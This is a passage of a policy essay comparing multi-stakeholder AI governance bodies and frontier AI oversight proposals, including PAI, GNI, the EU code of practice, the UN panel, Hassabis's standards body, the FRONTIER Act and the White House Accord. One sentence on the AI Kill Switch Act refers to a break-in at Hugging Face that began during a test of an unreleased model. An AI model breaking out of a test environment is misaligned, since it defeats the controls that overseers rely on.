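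After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in 2012 Japan replaced it with a new authority outside that ministry. The old regulator was a state agency rather than a multi-stakeholder body, but an AI council with industry votes would face the same suspicion of collusion.

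Suppose the 20-seat council approves a model by 11 votes to nine, with all five industry members in favour, and the model then helps someone start an epidemic. Even though the charter was fair and the members followed it, newspapers would report that the industry had outvoted the public, because the other 15 members had voted nine to six against release. The council could prevent this by requiring a majority of the members outside industry, as well as a majority overall, before any release, which would have blocked this model.

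The council could defend itself better if the outside members had also voted for release, because responsibility would be shared and critics could not blame industry votes alone. That might protect the idea of equal seats more than the members themselves. Civil society representatives who had approved the model would have to explain themselves to their own supporters, and some groups might leave to save their reputations. Published reasons and test results would help the council show that it had made an honest mistake, but they would help much less if the files showed that members had voted without seeing the evidence.

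## What AI bodies with mixed membership have achieved

No existing AI body gives government, industry, academia and civil society a quarter of the votes each. Several mix these groups in other proportions, and frontier AI developers take part in most of them. The best test of these bodies is whether they have changed what developers do. Evidence that they have is scarce, because most of them only advise and developers usually have several reasons for changing a practice.

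### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, and Apple soon joined them. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* states that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The first board had six of each. This gave companies half the votes, twice their share on a council divided equally among four groups, and governments had no group of their own. PAI later opened the company seats to firms other than the founders and let the board grow to 18, according to its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on board*.

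The equal split between company and non-profit directors on the board of the Partnership on AI (PAI) matters less than it might seem. Directors approve the overall research strategy and admit new partners, but they don't decide what individual projects conclude. Company directors therefore can't veto a finding they dislike, and non-profit directors can't vote through a recommendation. Partners are also free to ignore PAI's guidance.

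The Partnership on AI (PAI) received 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that no company can pay for a particular result. It would still struggle to replace half its income if several companies objected to its work at once.

PAI mainly produces guidance and research. PAI's own history, *Progress Through Partnership*, reports that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on how to treat the workers who label training data. This is the clearest example of a developer acting on PAI's advice. Meta cited PAI's norms on publishing research when it released the language model OPT-175B that year, but this is weaker evidence because Meta might have released the model in the same way without them. By 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft,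 had reported on how they applied PAI's framework for AI-generated media. None of these steps required a developer to delay or withhold a valuable model.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it told PAI's leaders that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen PAI change member companies' attitude. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, but recognised that PAI could not adopt that position while its members disagreed so widely. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, PAI's director, Terah Lyons, replied that PAI worked closely with companies to change their behaviour. VentureBeat also noted that PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed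 to its position papers, so outsiders could not easily tell who had influenced them.

The complaint fits PAI's structure, because equal board seats gave non-profits a say in running it but no control over what its corporate members built. Still, one resignation doesn't show that PAI had no effect, and any organisation with companies on its board would have struggled to support a ban on their products.

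PAI has since paid more attention to the most capable models. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing them safely and set up a policy committee with members from companies, universities and civil society. It has also begun to check what developers do. PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines whether 13 developers published information about how people used their models, what harm the models did and how users responded. According to Smith's summary, *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), a few leading developers were working out what to share, but the rest were slow to share anything. Outsiders had learned more about usage and possible effects on jobs, but still didn't know how common harms and serious incidents were.

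Ten years of voluntary cooperation through the Partnership on AI (PAI) have not made openness normal across the industry. Stanford HAI reports that developers' transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Openness might have declined further without PAI, but there is no comparison group to test this.

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI announced a public record of what organisations are doing to make AI responsible, along with an annual report on whether those actions work. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in a press release that the field has enough principles but lacks proof. The public will get access to the record in spring 2027.

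PAI also doesn't include every leading developer. Its annual report lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among its partners, but not Anthropic or SpaceXAI. Together, Anthropic and SpaceXAI accounted for about 30% of the computing capacity used by the five leading developers, by Epoch AI's median estimates. PAI's transparency report could still cover Anthropic because the researchers used public documents. In September 2026, Google and OpenAI were working with Anthropic on a separate standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

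### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, requires more of its corporate members than PAI does. They must follow principles on free expression and privacy, which matter most when a government demands user data or censorship, and let outsiders assess whether they comply. GNI doesn't judge whether AI models are safe to release, but Google, Meta and Microsoft have seats on its board.

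The Global Network Initiative's four groups don't have equal seats, although its *Who We Are* describes them as having "equal voice". Its *Governance Charter* requires major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. These decisions include expelling a member and placing a company on special review, a status for companies that break the rules or fail to correct a problem.

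| Group | Maximum seats | "No" votes from the group that block a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |

An independent chair has the thirteenth vote. The table assumes that every seat is filled and nobody steps aside because of a conflict of interest. The rule protects the smaller groups, since a single investor can stop a major decision that everyone else supports. It also lets companies protect each other from critics. If a director from the company under scrutiny stepped aside, three of the other five company directors could keep that company from being placed on special review.

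A new member company reports on itself after a year. An independent assessor then periodically examines its procedures and how it handled specific cases. The company chooses the assessor from those GNI has accredited and negotiates the fee, which gives assessors a reason to keep companies happy. GNI's board decides whether the company has complied. The board can't impose a fine, so expulsion is its strongest penalty.

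In the 2018–2019 round, the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) concluded that all 11 companies it assessed were making good-faith efforts to follow the principles. This could mean that regular assessment had improved their conduct, or that the board was lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the charter forbids members to disclose confidential information or even the subject of confidential discussions. Only board members could see the assessments until GNI later opened them to its accountability committee, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*. This change did not give the public access.

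The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left GNI over secrecy in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. It objected that the law might prevent companies from telling GNI about secret government orders. An AI body that copied GNI's assessments would face a similar problem with security secrets, although its members would still see more than PAI's partners do.

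### Writing the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's AI Office invited almost anyone with a stake in general-purpose AI to help draft the EU's code of practice for such models, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, smaller companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Participants had no votes and no fixed shares of the seats.

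Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts in writing and at large online meetings, and the chairs decided what to change. PAI was among the contributing organisations. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and 283 days after the opening meeting. Those 283 days are less than a third of the average time for a negotiated rule at the US Environmental Protection Agency, perhaps partly because the chairs didn't need the participants to agree.

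Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, because they knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. Civil society groups objected when the third draft moved several risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers only had to consider. Copyright holders thought the protection for their work was too weak.

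Companies complained that the code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Both sides had reason to complain whatever the chairs wrote, so their complaints don't prove that the text was balanced.

More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so Meta was the only one of the five leading developers to reject it. The chapter requires signatories to assess severe risks, set limits in advance, describe their safeguards to the AI Office and report serious incidents.

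The main reason to sign the code was that the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers, and signatories get a clearer route to compliance. Those duties bind Meta whether it signs or not, so refusing only means it must show compliance another way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to fine developers and order models off the market followed on 2 August 2026.

The Commission had begun to use its authority by November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check developers' statements about matters such as computing use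 and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own reports. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

The code's effect on developers is hard to separate from their earlier plans, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the drafting began. The code gave the Commission a common set of documents to request and a standard for judging them, which PAI's guidance never gave anyone. But developers send much of this material to the AI Office privately, so it does little to fill the gaps in public information that PAI found.

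### The AI Act's advisory forum

The AI Act also created a permanent advisory forum. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum*. They come from industry, academia and civil society and serve two-year terms. Five European agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all have seats, according to the Czech news report *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

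The EU AI Act calls for balanced membership of its Advisory Forum but doesn't set equal numbers. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members registered as non-profit organisations, or 21% of the total. ECNL, a European organisation that supports civil society and has a member on the forum, considers this too few. The other 79% include academic institutions as well as companies, so the figure doesn't show that industry has a majority.

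The delay in setting up the forum may have mattered more. The Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed. ECNL points out that in that time the EU worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI, and on a package of changes to the AI Act, without the forum's advice. The forum first met on 19 June 2026.

The AI Act Advisory Forum held its second meeting on 16 November, when the Commission had already had its enforcement powers for 106 days. Members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice. Equal leadership may give civil society more influence than its share of the members suggests. But the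 forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the member states' AI Board, and it has no power over developers. It is too new to show whether the Commission will follow its advice.

In June, the Commission appointed both the forum and a separate panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. Stakeholder groups can comment on the rules through the forum, but it has no equivalent power.

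### From a UN advisory body to the Geneva Dialogue

The UN has also moved from a mixed body towards separate roles for experts and stakeholder groups. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A Spanish government official and a Google executive co-chaired it. Members served in a personal capacity, so no group had a fixed share of the votes.

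The advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations. Two of them led the General Assembly to establish a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. This is a real achievement for a temporary body that could not make rules. But the body recommended that the UN build institutions, which governments could do without any developer's agreement.

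The scientific panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and are meant to be independent of governments, companies and the UN. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. According to IT-Online, the panel's main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel can give every government the same evidence but has no power to make a developer hand over data or act on its findings.

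The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher count of over 4,200.

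The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could bring large benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build their own skills.
- Poorer countries need more computing capacity, data and training.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
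- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points are broad enough for almost every country to accept, and none requires a developer to change anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the Dialogue's main difficulty, because the wide participation that makes it legitimate also makes substantial agreement harder.

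Five coalitions of civil society groups were pleased that the Dialogue existed but had little direct contact with governments there. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the starting point for AI development and to call for bans or moratoria on certain systems, including those that substantially help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The four areas of agreement include human rights, another of the coalitions' priorities, but not the precautionary approach or the call for bans or moratoria.

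The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will again be two diplomats, this time from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Who influenced the AI summits

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that, over time, civil society and academics gained more opportunities to speak but little influence over agendas or decisions.

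Few civil society groups attended the Bletchley summit. In 2025 the Paris organisers included outside groups in a steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main event. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the most open. India accredited events by civil society groups and admitted the general public, but these groups could not attend on the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. The discussions outside groups organised had little connection to the government talks that produced the final declaration.

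Hickok and colleagues have a stake in the argument because they help run a project that promotes wider participation, and one of them, Jhalak Kakkar, sits on GNI's board. They also base their assessment on how the summits were organised, not on a count of the proposals governments accepted or rejected. But the restrictions on attendance are easy to observe, and people who are not in the room usually find it harder to change a text.

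The summits affected developers in at least one case. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The companies had a great deal of freedom, since the promise was voluntary and each wrote its own framework. Still, this is clearer evidence of changed conduct than exists for most of the more balanced bodies. A public promise to governments, with a deadline, seems to have changed companies' conduct more than equal seats on PAI's board did.

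### Seats for groups or seats for experts

The case for independent experts is strongest when a body has to establish facts. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, set out a design for the UN panel before the General Assembly had settled its form. The design is meant to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy by giving each kind of participant a different task.

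| Participants | Role in the annual report |
|---|---|
| 15–20 independent experts | Write the text by consensus |
| 40 elected states | Approve the text or change its wording by a two-thirds vote; any state can add a footnote of dissent |
| Industry council | Comment on drafts; add a footnote if all its members agree |
| Civil society council | Comment on drafts; add a footnote if all its members agree |

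The experts' wording would stand unless 27 of the 40 states voted to change it, so 14 states could protect a finding that the others disliked. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so any 14 states could stop the UN from endorsing it. Morse and colleagues partly guard against this by having smaller groups of experts publish preliminary reports during the year. Even if states rejected the annual report, the public would already have seen much of the evidence.

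Companies could share what they know without a vote on the conclusions. Morse and colleagues think companies may share more if the meetings are regular. The unanimity rule for footnotes would limit both outside councils, and it could especially limit civil society, which is divided over access to powerful models.

The experts could not be current employees of a company or government, or earn significant consulting income from one. Former employees could serve, which would let the panel use recent inside knowledge. The explanation of the rule doesn't mention research grants, though, so the rule might admit some of the many academics whose work companies have funded.

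Independent experts also have less claim to decide how much risk other people should accept. Suppose they agree that a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic from 1% to 2% but would speed up medical research. They can explain both estimates, but they can't determine from their training whether the benefit is worth the danger. Stakeholder seats have the advantage here because the choice also concerns the people who could die in the epidemic or who need the medicine.

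The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) supports a similar division of roles for companies. It recommends deciding in advance why a company is taking part, what information it must provide and how others can check that information. In a survey of 32 private-sector participants, the most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both their organisations and the public. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and the survey doesn't show what frontier AI developers in particular would accept. But it suggests some companies might prefer clear duties to another voluntary forum.

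## Proposals for overseeing frontier AI, compared part by part

At least one proposal for an AI body comes close to the four-way equal model. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation in an organisation whose only task is to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because governments disagree too deeply about them. Members would accept a short set of principles on transparency, non-malicious use and minimum safety precautions. Regions or industries that wanted stricter rules could agree on them separately. The EU would start the organisation, since Bayer expects other countries to trust the EU more than they trust the United States or China.

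Bayer compared ICANN with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Bodies that adapted quickly tended to lack enforcement power, while those that had it often suffered from political conflict and inefficiency. The proposed organisation would try to combine the strengths of both by giving states the final decision on basic rules and letting smaller units handle emergencies.

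### The states' veto and the emergency units

States could veto foundational standards but not technical enforcement, so the groups would have unequal power even with equal seats. Bayer gives no voting rule, so this example assumes that each group votes as a bloc and a standard needs three of the four groups. Without a veto, each group has a Shapley-Shubik index of one quarter. With the veto, states are pivotal whenever they are third or fourth to join a coalition, so their index rises to one half and each other group's falls to one sixth.

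That calculation treats states as a single group. If any one state could use the veto, a country with a leading developer could block every standard its company disliked. Bayer doesn't specify whether states would hold the veto individually or as a group.

Keeping the veto out of enforcement would stop a government from shielding its own developer once the rules existed. But governments could argue about where rule-making ends and enforcement begins. A government could claim that the limit on how much help an AI system may give with a pathogen is a foundational question, which would bring back its veto. Employers at the International Labour Organization started a similar dispute when they challenged the experts' authority to interpret a treaty.

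For emergencies, Bayer proposes a Rapid-Response Operative Body and a Scientific Crisis Board that could meet within hours and draw on national authorities and scientific advisers. The plan doesn't specify who would sit on them. If only officials and company engineers did, the four groups would have an equal say in slow debates about principles but not in urgent decisions such as whether to stop a release.

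### Using access to models as leverage

Many customers use a leading model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's computers. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer. The customer never receives the model's files, so the developer can cut off access by cancelling the key. Bayer wants to use this control for public oversight. Any API that gives access to a high-risk model would have to be on a central register. Those who broke the principles could lose their registration or their keys, and the organisation could name them on a public list. Bayer also suggests a new top-level domain, .aiapi, for certified APIs.

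This would work better against customers than against developers. A disobedient developer would still run the computers, so removing its API from the register would hurt it only if customers, cloud companies or governments refused to deal with unregistered developers. Governments might have to require that refusal by law, although Bayer hopes to avoid relying on state coercion. Losing an .aiapi address would matter little to a company that could serve the same customers from a .com address. The .aiapi domain might also take years to arrive, since ICANN opened its last two application rounds 14 years apart.

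Bayer acknowledges that people could use unregistered or cloned APIs, or run models in closed private systems. Open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, are another gap because anyone with the files can run them without a key.

### What Bayer leaves open

Bayer wants rotating seats, open nominations for working groups, public comment on important decisions and a right of appeal. But the plan doesn't settle:

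- how many seats each group would have and who would fill them
- how many votes a decision would need
- whether a model could go on sale while members disagreed about it
- who would hear an appeal, and how quickly
- who would pay for the organisation

The voting threshold and the default outcome alone could determine whether the organisation worked. In the earlier calculation, the same four groups stopped a dangerous model from 10% to 99% of the time, depending on those two rules.

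### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposes putting experts in charge instead. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so he is proposing a regulator for his own company. The United States would set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, to decide which models count as "frontier" and test them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

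Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually add some that developers hadn't seen, to prevent them from training models to do well on those tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

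The essay calls for independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but gives no numbers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based partly on an interview, reports that independents would hold a majority on a board that also includes industry, government and open-source members. Neither account mentions reserved seats for civil society.

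The 30 days are also a maximum, so while the scheme was voluntary, a developer could take part and still submit its model only a week before release. That might leave too little time for difficult biological tests.

### How FINRA divides its board

Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

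FINRA's board has recently had 22 seats: 11 for public governors, ten for industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors in separate votes for small, medium and large firms, so the biggest brokers can't fill every industry seat. AI developers could use a similar split to protect smaller companies. A majority of the full board is 12, so the ten industry governors and the chief executive together are one vote short.

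But that protection depends on the public governors staying independent. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist warn of "composition drift", where new conflicts of interest among public members slowly pull a board away from public priorities. On a board of 22, two public governors hoping for consulting work from the industry would be enough to give the industry's ten governors a majority, even though the board would still formally have 11 public seats.

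FINRA's power also comes from law. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, so a broker can't escape a ruling by resigning. An AI version would need similar legal backing. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The SEC has far less expertise in pathogens than in stock markets, but giving the job to another agency would probably require a new law.

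### Five open questions

The authors of the Council on Foreign Relations article think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but that its success depends on five questions:

- **Independence:** how the body can take industry money without favouring the industry. They compare the risk to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.
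- **National security:** how to protect test results that would be valuable to spies, without turning the body into an arm of the intelligence services.
- **Legitimacy:** why other countries would accept an American body funded by American companies, and why the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent:** whether the body could demand models or would depend on each developer's permission, and how it could hire enough experts when most work for companies.
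- **Measurement:** how to certify a system that keeps changing, using tests that models soon outgrow.

Bayer's plan does better than Hassabis's on the part of legitimacy that concerns who participates, because states and civil society would take part from the start. It does no better on the issues covered, since its narrow mandate also excludes privacy and bias. Bayer narrowed the mandate to make it easier for governments to agree, but the public may be less interested as a result.

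Equal representation makes security harder. Bayer's organisation would bring rival states into the same body, and the United States might refuse to let Chinese officials see which prompts made an American model explain how to build a weapon. Hassabis would work with American national laboratories, which already handle secrets, but foreign governments would then have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

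The article's main remedy is to let companies pay for shared testing equipment while none of their money goes to the people who define what counts as safe. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the standards body's money and doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

### The same idea without the government

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have no government oversight, and the companies intended to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

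Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight but changed course after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports don't describe its board or its power to enforce decisions.

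Without a law behind it, the authority couldn't stop a member from leaving to avoid an expensive delay. The founders might also use the authority to burden competitors. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to an AFP story in *The Straits Times*. He supports guardrails but objects to who writes them. He has a commercial interest, since his company competes with the three founders. Still, a regulator supervised by government could at least hear his complaint, whereas the founders' own board would be judging a complaint against itself.

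### Brookings's two changes

Hassabis had also suggested an American-led standards body to the leaders of the G7 countries at their June 2026 summit in France. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the idea, provided that governments and civil society take part alongside companies and the standards are enforceable. It also recommends that the standards cover more than safety, including whether developers give smaller firms fair access to models and computing capacity. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, though its proposal would require more of them than Hassabis's would.

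Governments would oversee the whole process, so the proposal does not make the groups equal. It also does not specify the number of seats or who would break a tie between companies and civil society.

Its two precedents, both from finance, show that international standards can bind powerful companies when states enforce them. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes international banking harder. The Basel Committee wrote stricter capital rules after the 2008 crisis, and national regulators imposed them on banks. (Brookings credits the G7 with creating the committee after the crisis, but central bankers had founded it in 1974.) Public authorities make the decisions in both bodies, so neither precedent shows that campaigners and companies could have written those standards together.

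### Licensed private regulators

Another approach is to have government-licensed private organisations do the checking. The most detailed version is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The details here are from the July version, which Trahan has since revised.

Under that version, each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It could not itself block a model, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

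The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. As with expert panels, technical training doesn't settle that question, and here the verifier would also be a company hired by the developer.

Licensing is meant to keep verifiers honest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence from the industry or if models it had checked proved inadequately safe. In the second case, the verifier would keep its licence if it had warned the developer and proposed an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, which a fixed legal test would not allow.

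Competition between verifiers works less well when there are few clients. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million from each client, loses a client if it reports that client's model as unsafe, and loses its licence if it is caught hiding the problem. With five clients, losing the licence would cost it $100 million, so hiding the problem makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is below 20%. With one client, it loses $20 million either by reporting the problem or by being caught hiding it, so it is better off hiding the problem unless detection is certain. If five developers each hired a different verifier, all five would be in that position. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund.

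### A federal agency

Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. His position may be closer to Hassabis's than it seems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that both men and OpenAI's Sam Altman want outside testing before release and an American-led body that can limit access to dangerous systems. They differ mainly on who should hold that power.

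An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, so new designs stay out of service by default. But government agencies can depend on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that couldn't hire enough specialists might rely on developers' staff in the same way.

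Anthropic's lobbying has also raised doubts about how strict a law the company wants. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He considers the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

The US government already controls some releases without a published procedure. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, outsiders still could not tell which models the government's confidential framework covered.

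### The White House Accord

The newest arrangement already in place is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The signatories include the companies behind all five leading developers, plus the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of checks:

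- controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's own board

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor.

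On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January deadline. Academia and civil society have no role unless a company hires one of their members.

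### The bills in Congress

By 4 December three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and blocking orders | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
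| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Blocking orders, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's revision, without Obernolte's formal support |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. The Secretary of Commerce, however, would have emergency powers almost immediately.

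A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

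Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, so with every member voting, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

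### The proposals side by side

"Open" means that the proposal, or the reporting on it, doesn't settle the point. An asterisk marks an inference from the type of body.

| Proposal | Seats | Voting rule | Default outcome | Access to models | Speed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer's organisation | Equal for four groups, number open | Open, with a state veto on basic standards | Open | Register of APIs, inspection rights open | Emergency units meet within hours | Loss of registration or keys |
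| Hassabis's body | Independent majority, no civil society seats | Open | Release at first, later hold back until a pass | Voluntary at first, later required for US sales | Submission up to 30 days before release | None at first, later the US market |
| Standards Authority | Open | Open | Release* | Open | Launch planned by early 2027 | Open |
| Brookings's version | Companies, governments and civil society, numbers open | Open, under government oversight | Open | Audits of conduct | Open | Enforceable, method open |
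| July FRONTIER Act | No group seats | Officials decide | Release unless the Secretary acts | Verifier sees unredacted records | Referral within 72 hours | Federal law, with fines and criminal penalties |
| Amodei's agency | No group seats* | Officials decide* | Hold back, if it copies the FAA* | Open | Open | Power to block models |
| White House Accord | No group seats | None | Unchanged | Auditor chosen by the company | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | None |

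The plans with the most detail on enforcement give the four groups no seats, while the plan that represents them equally has no voting rule. This is partly because a bill has to specify powers that an essay can leave for later.

### A developer contests a finding

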